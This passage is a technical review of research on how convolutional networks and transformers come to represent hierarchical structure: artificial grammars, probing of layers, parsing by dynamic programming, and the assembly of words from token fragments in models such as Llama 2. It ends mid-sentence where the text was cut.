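A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so once it has learned to recognise words near the last letter, it can recognise them throughout the text. It can then relate the last letter to whole words, which correlate with it more strongly than single letters do. The theory predicts that, in this grammar, four times as much data should halve the amount by which a transformer's error exceeds its minimum, and quarter that amount for a convolutional network. The measured curves matched both predictions.

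Locally connected networks, which have local fields but don't share weights between positions, kept pace with the convolutional networks for the first two steps and then fell behind. Their later steps had the same shape as the transformer's. So the convolutional networks' advantage at higher levels comes mainly from sharing weights rather than from local fields.

### The paired replacement test

A network could lower its prediction error by encoding hidden symbols or by memorising many letter sequences. To distinguish the two, Cagnetta and Wyart change the same stretch of text in two ways. They either replace a hidden symbol with a randomly chosen symbol of the same level, or keep the symbol and draw a new spelling for it. In "abac", replacing Q with P could give "abab", while respelling Q could give "abbb". A state that encodes the symbol should change when the symbol is replaced and stay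 the same when it is respelled.

They applied the test to every layer of a four-layer convolutional network whose filters matched the tree. For each layer, they divided the effect of respelling by the effect of replacement. As the training set grew, the ratio fell from near 1 to nearly 0, around the same sizes at which the prediction error dropped. Only layers above level $l$ became invariant to the spelling of level-$l$ symbols, as in the classification task.

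In a 2025 study, Cagnetta and colleagues repeated the test on four-layer transformers but reported results only for the last layer. Early in training, only a change to the letter just before the missing one had much effect on that layer's state. Later, replacing a hidden symbol began to affect the state, first for symbols at the lowest level and then for those at each higher level. Respelling also affected the state for a while at each stage, but this effect then almost disappeared.

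This is good evidence for identity and invariance in a transformer, and it did not require filters that match the tree. It is not evidence about order, because a single layer cannot show where each level first appeared. The last layer's state responded to hidden symbols of every level, as the task requires. Predicting the last letter depends on the neighbouring letters, the neighbouring word, the neighbouring phrase and so on up to the top, so a last layer that contained only the largest constituent would predict badly.

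The result may not fully extend to ordinary transformers. The transformers tested had only attention layers, and the formula that defines them has no residual connections. Such connections make complete invariance less likely. The random replacements also often break the grammar, whereas a respelled text is always grammatical. In these experiments a quarter of all pairs are valid, so a random new symbol fits its neighbour only about a quarter of the time. Part of the difference between the effects of the two changes could therefore be a response to invalid text. Limiting the replacements to symbols that fit would rule out this explanation.

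### Order across the layers of a transformer

Three studies used probes to look for an order across the layers of transformers trained on artificial grammars. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2025) trained transformers that read in both directions on texts generated from fixed binary trees. They varied how many levels of the tree produced correlations in the data. Successive layers reconstructed correlations over longer distances, which corresponded to the levels of the tree.

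Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, found a similar progression in left-to-right transformers. Early layers collected local patterns, and later ones combined them into a compact summary for predicting the next symbol. They also built by hand a transformer that parses such texts with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. The trained models resembled it. The number of levels in a regular tree also grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so a fixed number of layers per level is enough.

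The most exact correspondence is in Parley's *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (2026). Parley trained a three-layer transformer on a three-level grammar in which every constituent has three parts. At each stage of training, Parley used a probe to predict the last letter from the state after each layer. When the model had learned $k$ levels of rules, after layer $k$ the probe reached the best prediction those rules allow.

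These results support the order claim for transformers, whose first layer could in principle draw on the whole text. But Parley's probe measured prediction quality at each depth, not which constituent the state contained. A network with exactly one layer per level also has little room to arrange the levels differently. All three results depend on a regular tree.

### What a regular tree leaves out

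In the Random Hierarchy Model, a new word begins every $s$ letters. A network can tell where constituents begin and end from position alone, so success on these texts is not evidence for the boundary claim. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* notes that parsing is unnecessary when the tree is fixed. The spellings are also unambiguous, whereas in English "leaves" can be a noun or a verb.

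In natural language, the same type of phrase can occur at different levels of the tree. In "the owner of the old boat", one noun phrase contains another, so a layer reserved for noun phrases would have to handle both. The Random Hierarchy Model excludes such cases because each level has its own symbols. It also gives equal probability to every way of expanding a symbol into lower-level symbols, whereas a few words account for a large part of real text.

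Cagnetta and Wyart mention earlier experiments by other researchers in which some training texts fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a simpler rule without a hierarchy. Neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical grammar. In the Random Hierarchy Model, networks can predict well efficiently only by using the hierarchy, so their success does not show that they would learn a hierarchy from natural text when a simpler rule also works.

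### From artificial to natural text

One part of the theory can be tested on text whose tree is unknown. If correlations weaken with distance, a limited training set reveals them only up to a certain distance, and a model should not benefit from context beyond that distance. Cagnetta and Wyart tested this on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, which they fed to small transformers one character at a time.

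In the Shakespeare text, correlations between characters fell with distance $t$ roughly as $t^{-1.4}$. Sampling noise falls as $P^{-1/2}$, where $P$ is the size of the training text. Setting the two equal predicts that the text needed to use $t$ characters of context grows as $t^{2.8}$, so doubling the usable context should take about seven times as much text. As predicted, models with a short context stopped improving at smaller training sets than models with a long one. When the researchers rescaled the learning curves by the predicted amounts, the curves for different context lengths coincided, for both Shakespeare and Wikipedia.

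Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, extended the theory to predict how quickly a language model's error falls with more data. They used two properties of the text. The correlation between tokens falls with distance as $n^{-\beta}$, and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$, approaches its minimum as $n^{-\gamma}$. If the model quickly learns to use all the context whose correlations it can detect, its remaining error should fall as

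$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, they measured $\beta=0.88$ and $\gamma=0.325$, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they measured $\beta=0.94$ and $\gamma=0.265$, which gives 0.141. Ten times as much data should reduce the remaining error by about 35% for TinyStories and 28% for WikiText. The learning curves of transformers trained from scratch were consistent with both predictions, with no parameters adjusted to fit those curves.

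There are too many possible contexts to count directly, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the errors of models trained on the largest samples. The estimate therefore depends partly on the models. However, different designs, including some that were not transformers, gave similar values, so $\gamma$ appears to be a property of the text.

The success of this formula supports a version of the reach claim about training, that models learn to use more distant text when they have more data. It does not support the other claims about layers, because both studies measured prediction errors, not hidden states. The 2026 derivation doesn't assume a tree, so it would give the same prediction for any text with the same two rates of decay. The usable context was also short. Even with the largest training sets, it was a few tens of tokens, which is enough for a few sentences but not for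 the structure of longer paragraphs.

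## Grammars that require global parsing

Trees in the Random Hierarchy Model have a fixed shape, so a network can find constituents by counting positions. If a grammar has rules of different lengths, the boundaries vary from text to text, and a network has to work out where each constituent ends as well as what it is. These grammars therefore test the claim about boundaries as well as the claims about identity and order.

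### Local ambiguity

The first three words of "The complex houses sixty families" look like a noun phrase about complicated houses. Only the rest of the sentence shows that "complex" is the noun and "houses" is the verb. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* uses "the complex houses" to illustrate local ambiguity, where a stretch of text has several possible analyses by itself, but often only one fits the whole text.

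Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed artificial grammars with a lot of local ambiguity. Their texts contain only the letters 1, 2 and 3. Here are a few rules from one grammar, with the symbols renamed.

| Symbol | Possible parts |
|---|---|
| D | 12 |
| E | 121 or 11 |
| F | DD |
| G | ED |

The text "1212" is an F, made of 12 and 12, and "12112" is a G, made of 121 and 12. Both begin with "121", but the first constituent is 12 in the F and 121 in the G, so a model that has read only "121" cannot determine where the first constituent ends.

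### Joining short spans into longer ones

Checking every possible tree is impractical because the number of trees grows exponentially with the length of the text. Dynamic programming instead solves each small problem once, stores the answer and reuses it. A text of 300 letters has only 45,150 spans, or unbroken stretches of letters.

For each span and symbol, the parser stores a value DP$(i,j,a)$. It is 1 if the letters after position $i$, up to and including position $j$, can form the symbol $a$, and 0 otherwise. Longer spans come from joining shorter ones:

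$$\text{DP}(k,j,a)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad \text{DP}(k,i,b)=1 \ \text{ and } \ \text{DP}(i,j,c)=1$$

for some dividing point $i$ and some rule that rewrites $a$ as $bc$.

In "12112", the parser first finds four short constituents: D from 0 to 2, E from 0 to 3, E from 2 to 4, and D from 3 to 5. The E from 0 to 3 ends where the last D begins, and the grammar has the rule G → ED, so the parser sets DP(0,5,G) to 1. The first D also ends where the second E begins, but no rule has DE alone on its right-hand side. Those two entries remain in the store although they are not part of the final tree.

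The inside algorithm uses the same procedure but stores probabilities instead of ones and zeros, so it gives the probability that a symbol produces a span.

*Deep networks learn to parse* extends the counting argument for the Random Hierarchy Model to labelled texts whose constituents have two or three parts. Neighbouring letters correlate more strongly with the label if they form a constituent than if a boundary separates them. Some letter triples correlate with the label only because they contain a two-letter constituent, so the proposed learning algorithm subtracts that contribution first. The theory predicts how the amount of training data must grow with the number of symbols and rules. Convolutional networks and transformers matched this prediction on grammars with two and three levels of rules.

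### What a language model stores

Allen-Zhu and Li's main grammars have seven levels, counting the letters and the single symbol at the top. Every level below the top has three symbols, and in the hardest grammar each symbol has three or four rules. Each constituent has two or three parts, so a text can have up to $3^6 = 729$ letters. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the hardest grammar produces more than $10^{80}$ texts, too many to memorise.

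The models were 12-layer transformers, the same size as the smallest GPT-2, trained to predict the next letter. The training data contained 4.9 billion letters and no information about the trees. The models learned to continue unfamiliar texts in ways that mostly obeyed the grammar.

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a linear probe to predict each letter's ancestors, which are the constituents that contain it at each of the five levels between the letters and the top. The probe takes a weighted sum of the last layer's states across the whole text. Its weights depend on the positions but not on the letters, so the probe cannot parse the text by itself. As a baseline, they applied the same method to an untrained transformer. The accuracies for the hardest grammar, in per cent, were as follows.

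| Level above the letters | Plain GPT | GPT with relative positions | Fixed uniform attention | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 2 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 68.6 |

The plain GPT beats the untrained network by about 50 percentage points at level 3 but only 17 at level 5. The untrained network probably scores high at level 5 because there is little to guess. A text has only two or three constituents at that level, and in one of the published grammars, three of the four rules for the top symbol begin with the same constituent.

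### Constituent ends as storage places

The probe above can use states from anywhere in the text, including those after the letter in question. But a left-to-right model can represent a whole constituent only at its last letter or later.

Allen-Zhu and Li therefore limited the probe to the state at a constituent's last letter, or to that state and its two neighbours. The probe still identified the constituent almost perfectly. This supports the identity claim and shows that a left-to-right model holds the information at or near the constituent's last letter. A study that averaged the states over all the constituent's letters, or examined only the first, could miss it.

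A second probe predicted whether a constituent ends at a given position. At level 2 it was correct 98.3% of the time, against 85.6% for the untrained network. At level 5 the figures were 99.7% and 99.4%, because ends are so rare at that level that always answering "no" is nearly always correct. The evidence that the model marks boundaries is therefore much clearer for small constituents than for large ones.

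DeBERTa, a transformer trained to fill in hidden letters using the text on both sides, stored little about the higher levels at the ends of constituents. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that this training does little to train the model to identify the larger constituents, because about 20 neighbouring letters are enough to guess a hidden one.

### Attention between adjacent ends

Much of the attention in the trained GPT models depended simply on distance. Some heads concentrated on nearby letters and others on more distant ones. To see what else affected attention, Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average weight for each distance:

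$$B_{j\to i} = A_{j\to i} - \bar{A}_{j-i}$$

Here $A_{j\to i}$ is the weight that position $j$ gives to the earlier position $i$, and $\bar{A}_{j-i}$ is the average weight for all pairs that far apart. The remaining attention favoured constituent ends and fell sharply one letter to either side of them. It was strongest between the end of one constituent and the nearest earlier end, including when the two ends were at different levels.

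In "12112", information about the E is near position 3 and information about the D is near position 5. To join the E and D into a G, the model has to combine this information, which it can do if position 5 attends to position 3.

Attention in these models is therefore selective in how far it reaches. A constituent three levels above the letters can have from 8 to 27 letters. Suppose a head at its last letter attended only to the end of the previous constituent. If all 20 lengths were equally common, a map averaged by distance would show a weight of 5% at every distance from 8 to 27. The map would suggest a broad, weak window, although the head attends to a single position in every text. Such a map records the same average that Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted.

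### Levels across layers

In an appendix, Allen-Zhu and Li probed all 12 layers of two of their models. The ancestors and boundaries of constituents near the top of the tree became readable only in deeper layers. This supports the claim that larger units become readable in later layers, even when constituents vary in length. A linear probe could still miss information that an earlier layer holds in a non-linear form.

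The last layer held information about every level of the hierarchy, as in the transformers that Cagnetta and colleagues tested. In the plain GPT, the smallest constituents could be identified perfectly from that layer, and the largest fairly well.

The levels also appeared in order during training. After 2,500 training steps, the probe's accuracy was 99.5% for level 1. For level 5 it was 68.7%, almost the same as in the untrained network, and it rose to 80.5% after 50,000 steps.

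The main grammars have regular levels, like those of the Random Hierarchy Model, which makes a clean order easier to find. Allen-Zhu and Li got similar last-layer results with less regular grammars, in which a constituent may have only one part.

### Is the model using dynamic programming?

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that their GPT models largely imitate dynamic programming. The hidden states contain the constituents a parser would store, and attention connects the positions the parser would join. Allen-Zhu and Li do not claim to have found a particular algorithm, because the same computation can run in very many orders.

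The probes tested only the constituents in the correct tree, so a model that finds the tree by any method could pass. Dynamic programming also stores candidates that later drop out, such as the E from 2 to 4 in "12112". Finding these rejected candidates in the model's states would be more specific evidence of dynamic programming. The probes also don't test whether the model uses the constituents they detect.

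The attention evidence also has a problem. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison models cannot direct its attention to constituent ends, because its eight heads average over the previous 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 letters, whatever the text says. Yet on the hardest grammar it encoded the higher levels better than the plain GPT did, as the table above shows. Its predictions were also closer to the true probabilities, with an average divergence of 0.0011, compared with 0.0046 for the plain GPT (zero is perfect).

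Selective attention is therefore not necessary for learning these grammars, although it may help. The GPT with relative positions, which can attend selectively, had a divergence of only 0.0004. The comparison is imperfect because the uniform-attention model has wider hidden states and because Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem in a simpler language of nested brackets. A textbook parser for this language keeps a list of open brackets, so a natural attention pattern would focus on the most recent unmatched bracket. Two-layer transformers with at least 97% accuracy usually did not show this pattern.

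Wen and colleagues proved that such a transformer can succeed if matching brackets cancel. In "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" could be opposite vectors, leaving only the "[" that still needs closing. Even uniform attention can satisfy this condition. So a transformer can parse without attention that looks like a parser, and finding such attention isn't enough to identify the algorithm. A better test of Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation would be to block attention between adjacent ends in a trained model and check whether it stops recognising the larger constituents.

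### Parsing in masked models

In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) examined models like BERT, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. They proved that if a probabilistic context-free grammar generated the text, the Inside-Outside algorithm gives the best possible predictions. This algorithm extends the inside algorithm by also computing the probabilities of the text surrounding each span.

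They also designed a transformer that runs the algorithm exactly. For an English grammar and a sentence of 25 words, it would need about 1,600 attention heads in each layer, states with 80,000 numbers and 50 layers. The standard BERT has 12 heads per layer, states with 768 numbers and 12 layers. An approximate version needs only 15 heads per layer but still needs about two layers for every word of the sentence.

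To find out what trained models do, Zhao and colleagues generated text from the English grammar, so that it followed English syntax but the meanings of the words didn't help in parsing it. They trained versions of RoBERTa on this text and probed for the probability the algorithm assigns to each span. These probabilities also cover spans outside the correct tree, which Allen-Zhu and Li's probes did not test. For ten-word spans in real English sentences, the predictions of a small non-linear probe correlated at 0.77 with the algorithm's values, and those of a linear probe at 0.51.

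However, a three-layer model did almost as well as the 12-layer one, with a correlation of 0.75 for the non-linear probe. In Zhao's design, each layer handles spans of one length, so three layers could not reach spans of ten words. The trained models seem to encode something close to the algorithm's results without following those steps.

English syntax may not require much global parsing. Allen-Zhu and Li extracted a grammar from a standard collection of parsed English sentences and found it far easier than their artificial ones. For example, an adverb followed by an adjective always belongs to an adjective phrase, so the local context is enough to identify the phrase. A GPT with only 135,000 parameters learned to produce sentences that obeyed this grammar about 95% of the time, but it could not learn the hardest artificial grammar.

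### What a transformer can represent

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can process a grammar one level per layer. For a grammar with $d$ levels of rules, the design has $d$ attention layers followed by $5d+7$ layers without attention, which compute the possible next words. Its depth therefore grows with the height of the tree, not with the length of the sentence as in Zhao's design.

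Attention in this design depends only on position, and each layer has a separate head for every possible tree shape. If every constituent can have two or three parts, there are 1,872 shapes with three levels of rules and more than 6.5 billion with four. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not practical for complex real-world grammars.

Their theorem also requires all the rules for a given symbol to have the same number of parts. Allen-Zhu and Li's hardest grammar breaks this condition, so the theorem does not directly explain their results. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist for a restricted class of grammars, but not that training finds them.

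### Hierarchical and flat training data

*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) compared what identical transformers learn from hierarchical and flat artificial text. The hierarchical text consisted of documents divided into segments, sentences and grammatical roles such as subject and verb. In the flat text, each word depended only on a fixed number of preceding words.

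After about 4,000 training steps on the hierarchical text, the model had learned which words could come next. Distances between its hidden states came to match distances in the tree only later in training. The match was best in layers 5 to 10, where a tree reconstructed from the states shared about 90% of its links with the true tree. The match was weaker in later layers, which fits the expectation that the last layers shift towards predicting the next word.

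Unlike the model trained on flat text, the model trained on hierarchical text also developed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. Rohweder and colleagues attribute the difference to hierarchy, but their hierarchical documents also differed from one another in which words were common, so earlier parts of a document helped predict later words even without nested phrases. They controlled the data more closely in a smaller experiment, but there "hierarchy" meant one hidden variable shared by segments of fixed length, not a syntax tree.

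Another difference is that later layers in the hierarchical model compensated when one layer's contribution was removed, which researchers call the Hydra effect. This makes the use claim harder to test. If an intervention on a constituent's state changes nothing, the model may still have used that state and then recovered the information elsewhere.

### When a simpler rule also fits

Much ordinary text is consistent with both a hierarchical rule and a simpler one. For example, a model could turn "The boat will pass the ferry that can float" into a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb (a hierarchical rule) or the first auxiliary in the sentence (a linear rule). Both give "Will the boat pass the ferry that can float?"

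The two rules turn "The boat that can float will pass the ferry" into different questions. The hierarchical rule gives "Will the boat that can float pass the ferry?", while the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Can the boat that float will pass the ferry?" Researchers train models only on question pairs that fit both rules, then test them on sentences like this one.

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported a strong preference for the linear rule. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with five objectives and found that the result depends on the objective. Only language modelling, which requires the model to predict every word of the statement as well as the question, consistently led to hierarchical generalisation.

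Ahuja and colleagues also removed selected attention heads and found that separate parts of the same model followed the hierarchical and the linear rule. Both parts coexisted throughout training, even when the whole model mostly followed one rule. A probe or a set of correct answers could therefore reveal a hierarchical mechanism without ruling out others.

They suggest that transformers tend to learn whichever grammar explains the training data more simply, which in most of their comparisons was the hierarchical one. When they built a case where a linear grammar was simpler, the models did not generalise hierarchically.

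Training on more natural text does not guarantee a hierarchical preference either. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, after removing deeply nested sentences and sentences with another noun phrase between the subject and its verb. The models then chose between sentences such as "Dogs on the donkey play the cello" and the same sentence with "plays". They were right 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They therefore did not reliably follow the hierarchical rule, though this does not prove that they followed the linear one.

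The models had two stages of training. Adding the missing kinds of sentence to the first stage raised the score to only 61.5% when both stages were in English, and to 54.5% when the first was in German. Each stage used 50 million tokens, so these results are weak evidence about models trained on vastly more text. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) cites several studies in which pretraining did produce a hierarchical preference.

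Yamaguchi and colleagues then repeated the English experiment but gave the same words different token numbers in the two stages. The first stage no longer helped, so what these small models had carried over from it depended on particular tokens rather than on an abstract rule about subjects and verbs.

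## Letters to words

Word boundaries are the easiest to locate in natural text, and researchers have traced in detail how words form inside models. Most of this work concerns detokenization, in which models combine word fragments into words. Models that start from letters are less common, and the evidence about their layers is harder to interpret.

### Whole words in hidden states

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for whole words in the hidden states of several language models, mainly the 32-layer Llama 2-7B. A tokenizer might split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", so "appiness" is the first token whose hidden state can represent the whole word.

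The researchers took the state at a word's last fragment and inserted it where the word would normally stand in a new prompt, which told the model to repeat the word. They counted the word as decoded if the model wrote out all its fragments. This usually worked with a state that had passed through only three to five layers, though some words needed up to 15. The success rate peaked at 64%, with states from layers 5 to 7. No layer's state worked for 23% of the words that the tokenizer splits.

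Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no internal entry for those words. Some of the 23% may instead be failures of the method, since a state can contain a word in a form that the early layers cannot process as input. The successes are also ambiguous, because a state that only listed "un", "h" and "appiness" would let the model write them out even if it had never combined them.

Other experiments in the study make a mere list less likely. One compared 10,000 real words with nonwords made by shuffling fragments between words while keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. A simple classifier told the two groups apart with 89% accuracy from the state at the last fragment at layer 13, but with only 61% accuracy from the state at the second-to-last fragment, so the difference arises mainly once the word is complete. This shows that the model distinguishes real words from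 nonwords, but not that the state specifies which word it is.

Words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole provide better evidence of identity. The researchers split such words, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the state at the last piece with every vector in the model's input table. At layer 15, the closest vector was the whole word's for more than 80% of the words. When they added typos instead, the closest vector was the correctly spelled word's in about 40% of cases. The typo result also gives some support for invariance, because different letters led to similar states.

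Decoding peaks around layers 5 to 7 with the repetition prompt and around layer 15 with the comparison to the input table. The two tests also used different words. The layer at which a word becomes readable therefore depends partly on the test, and neither result shows exactly which layer the word forms in.

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model uses the assembled word by removing some outputs of its feed-forward networks (MLPs). In split words such as "eat" and "ing", they removed only the outputs that already matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could recover from the hidden states fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of outputs at random had almost no effect. Some drop was to be expected, because they had selected the outputs for their resemblance to the word they then looked for.

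Asking about a word's meaning is a better test of whether the model uses the outputs that match the word. The researchers split the names of countries in two and asked the model for each country's capital. It answered 88% of the questions correctly with nothing removed, 74% after they removed outputs at random, and 41% after they removed the outputs that matched the country's name. The later steps that find the capital therefore depended on the matching outputs.

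Kaplan and colleagues also turned the states of assembled words into new vocabulary entries, so that the model received one vector instead of several fragments. They kept the model's weights fixed and briefly trained a small adjustment to the new entries. On Wikipedia text, the model then predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% with its original vocabulary. Entries that started from the average of the fragments' vectors gave only 47.3%. Later layers can therefore use an assembled state as a single unit.

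### How two fragments combine

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama 2-7B assembles words, component by component. They took words that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "poor", and also gave them to the model in two pieces, "po" and "or". They measured success by the cosine similarity between the state at "or" and the state at the intact "poor" in the second-to-last layer. This is in effect a synonym exchange in which different tokens spell the same word.

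Invariance at the level of words is common but far from complete. Among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

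The main experiments use pairs of split words that share one fragment. For example, "poor" and "error" share the second fragment when split as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The split of "poor" succeeds, with a similarity of 0.91, and the split of "error" fails, with 0.48. Any difference between the states at the shared "or" must come from the first fragment, and only attention can bring that information to "or".

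Busigin and Pinter ran the model on "po" + "or" and saved the output of the attention step at "or" in layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero). They then ran the model on "err" + "or" and replaced the same output with the saved one. If the saved output carries the information needed to build "poor", the final state should move towards "poor", even though the text spells "error".

Over 6,409 such pairs, the patch raised the average similarity to the other word from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful split scored 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component at any layer. Patching in an attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8%. The model's most likely next token also matched that of the intact "poor", or the equivalent word in each pair, more often, rising from 3.5% of cases before the patch to 28% after.

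Attention at layer 1 also moves information between separate words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the patch on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. (This measure differs slightly from the earlier one because two words have no single-token form.) The tokens are adjacent in both tests, so distance cannot explain the difference. The early attention step therefore does much more within words than between them, at least for simple pairs. Pairs with a joint meaning, such as "hot dog", would make a harder comparison.

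The researchers then reversed the design, using word pairs that share the first fragment. "Folder" succeeds when split as "fo" + "lder" (0.94), while "food" fails as "fo" + "od" (0.51). Attention brings almost the same information to the second fragment in both words. Patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of the layer-1 feed-forward network closed 53%.

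Busigin and Pinter conclude that the model assembles a word in two steps. Attention first copies a signal about the first fragment to the position of the second. The feed-forward network then combines that signal with the second fragment. Three attention heads carry most of the signal, and patching all three at once closes 39% of the gap. The signal does not yet represent the whole word, as its cosine similarity to the intact word's vector is only 0.053.

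The evidence for the first step is stronger than for the second. In the "folder" and "food" pairs, the second fragments differ, so the patched feed-forward output could carry information about "lder" alone rather than the whole word. The pairs with a shared second fragment partly answer this objection, because patching feed-forward outputs still closed up to 28% of the gap, at layer 2. These outputs therefore also depend on the first fragment, but so would a simple sum of separate contributions from each fragment. Crossing two first fragments with two second fragments and calculating the mixed difference would show whether the network combines the fragments rather than just adding their contributions.

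The two studies give different accounts of how the feed-forward network finds the word. Kaplan and colleagues describe the network as retrieving it from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the layer-1 feed-forward output by factors between 0 and 4 and found that similarity to the intact word rose smoothly up to the normal strength of 1 and then declined. They argue that because there was no threshold, the network can't be retrieving discrete entries. However, they scaled the network's output, and even if the network had looked up a discrete entry, adding more or less of that entry to the state would probably have a gradual effect. Varying the network's input gradually would be a more direct test.

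Longer words take more layers, though not in proportion to their length. Busigin and Pinter measured this by patching the whole state at the last fragment instead of one component. This closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words of two fragments and by layer 6 for words of six. The middle fragments relay information. In words of five fragments, replacing the states at all three middle fragments lowered the final similarity by up to 21%, even though those fragments were identical in both words.

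The 80% mark shows when enough information about the word has reached the last fragment. The word does not have to be complete by then, because the later layers still run after the patch and may finish it. This could explain why Kaplan and colleagues often could not decode words until several layers later.

### Twelve models, two time scales

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter examined, but the number of layers they took varied widely. It depended most clearly on how a model represents the positions of tokens. Rotary encoding gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. Older designs add a learned vector for each absolute position, so the model has to compute the distance. BLOOM uses a third method, ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The table gives the first layer, counted from zero, at which patching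 the last fragment's state closed 80% of the gap.

| Position method | Models | Two fragments | Three fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Llama 2 is thus among the faster models. In the two largest versions of GPT-2, patching the whole state after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. This fits the very narrow early windows that Skrill and Norman-Haignere measured in the smallest GPT-2. In BLOOM, words split into four pieces did not reach the 80% mark until layer 17 of 30.

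Model size, tokenizer and training text did not separate the fast models from the slow ones. Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary encoding lets one attention head find the preceding fragment in one step, but they have not tested this. Training otherwise identical models with different position encodings would test it.

A larger limit is that the method covers only words that also exist as a single token, because it compares each split word with an intact version. This leaves out rare words, technical terms and most names, for which detokenization probably matters most. The input is also unusual, since the tokenizer would not normally split "poor". Kaplan and colleagues did study words that the tokenizer splits, but their repetition test provides less evidence about the mechanism.

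Together, the two studies give good evidence that language models form states for whole words and use them. They also show that words often form in early layers, but they did not measure phrases or sentences, so they cannot show that those form later. Both studies started from fragments of several letters, so neither shows how letters become words.

### Text without spaces

*Tabula nearly rasa* (Hahn and Baroni, 2019) is an early study of models that start from letters. Hahn and Baroni trained two- or three-layer recurrent networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text in English, German and Italian. They removed all the spaces, so the networks had to learn where words began and ended from the statistics of the letters and remaining punctuation.

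To test for word-level knowledge, researchers fed words letter by letter into a trained network, then trained a simple probe to tell nouns from verbs using the network's final state after each word. The probe was trained on only 20 words and tested on nearly a thousand others. All the German words ended in "-en" and all the Italian ones in "-re", so the probe could not use the ending to tell them apart. With a long short-term memory network, it classified 89% of the German words and 95% of the Italian ones correctly.

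Other letters in a word can still hint at its class. As a control, Hahn and Baroni trained a network only to reproduce isolated words, so it learned about spelling but not context. Probes on this network reached 65% for German and 83% for Italian. The networks trained on running text had therefore learned something about how words are used in sentences.

Probes were much less successful with a more abstract property, whether a German noun is plural. A probe trained to recognise plurals ending in "-n", "-s" or "-e" was tested on plurals that change only a vowel, such as "Äpfel" (apples). It was right 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

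These results support identity in the limited sense that the state contains a word's class. They are weaker evidence that the network finds words by itself, because the researchers chose where each word ended. Their finding that some units had specialised in detecting word boundaries is more relevant to that question, although those units may also respond to other linguistic boundaries. The study does not address order, and small recurrent networks from 2019 are now mainly of historical interest.

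### A byte model with 28 layers

*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal structure of a much larger model, with one billion parameters and 28 layers. A quarter of its layers use ordinary attention, and the rest use a recurrent mechanism called Gated DeltaNet. The team trained this and other byte-level models, with up to three billion parameters, without a separate word-level stage.

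In one experiment, the model copied phrases such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily" with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention was concentrated near the ends of the original words, and several successive letters of the copy attended to the same position. One would expect this pattern if the model stored a summary of each word at its last letter, as Allen-Zhu and Li's transformers did with the constituents of artificial grammars.

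However, the model receives more than single letters. Its input vector at each byte is the average of five vectors, one for the byte itself and one each for the last five, six, seven and eight bytes. A calculation called hashing assigns these longer sequences to a limited number of learned vectors, so unrelated sequences sometimes share one. Every word in the copying test had five letters, so the input at each word's last letter included a vector for the whole word before the first layer ran. The attention pattern may partly reflect this design.

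The other experiment tested whether the model needs separate letters throughout. Wang and colleagues used a smaller byte model to divide each prompt into short spans, starting a new one wherever the next byte was hard to predict. The spans averaged about four bytes. Within a chosen range of layers, they replaced the bytes of each span with a single average state. After those layers, they returned the result to the individual bytes:

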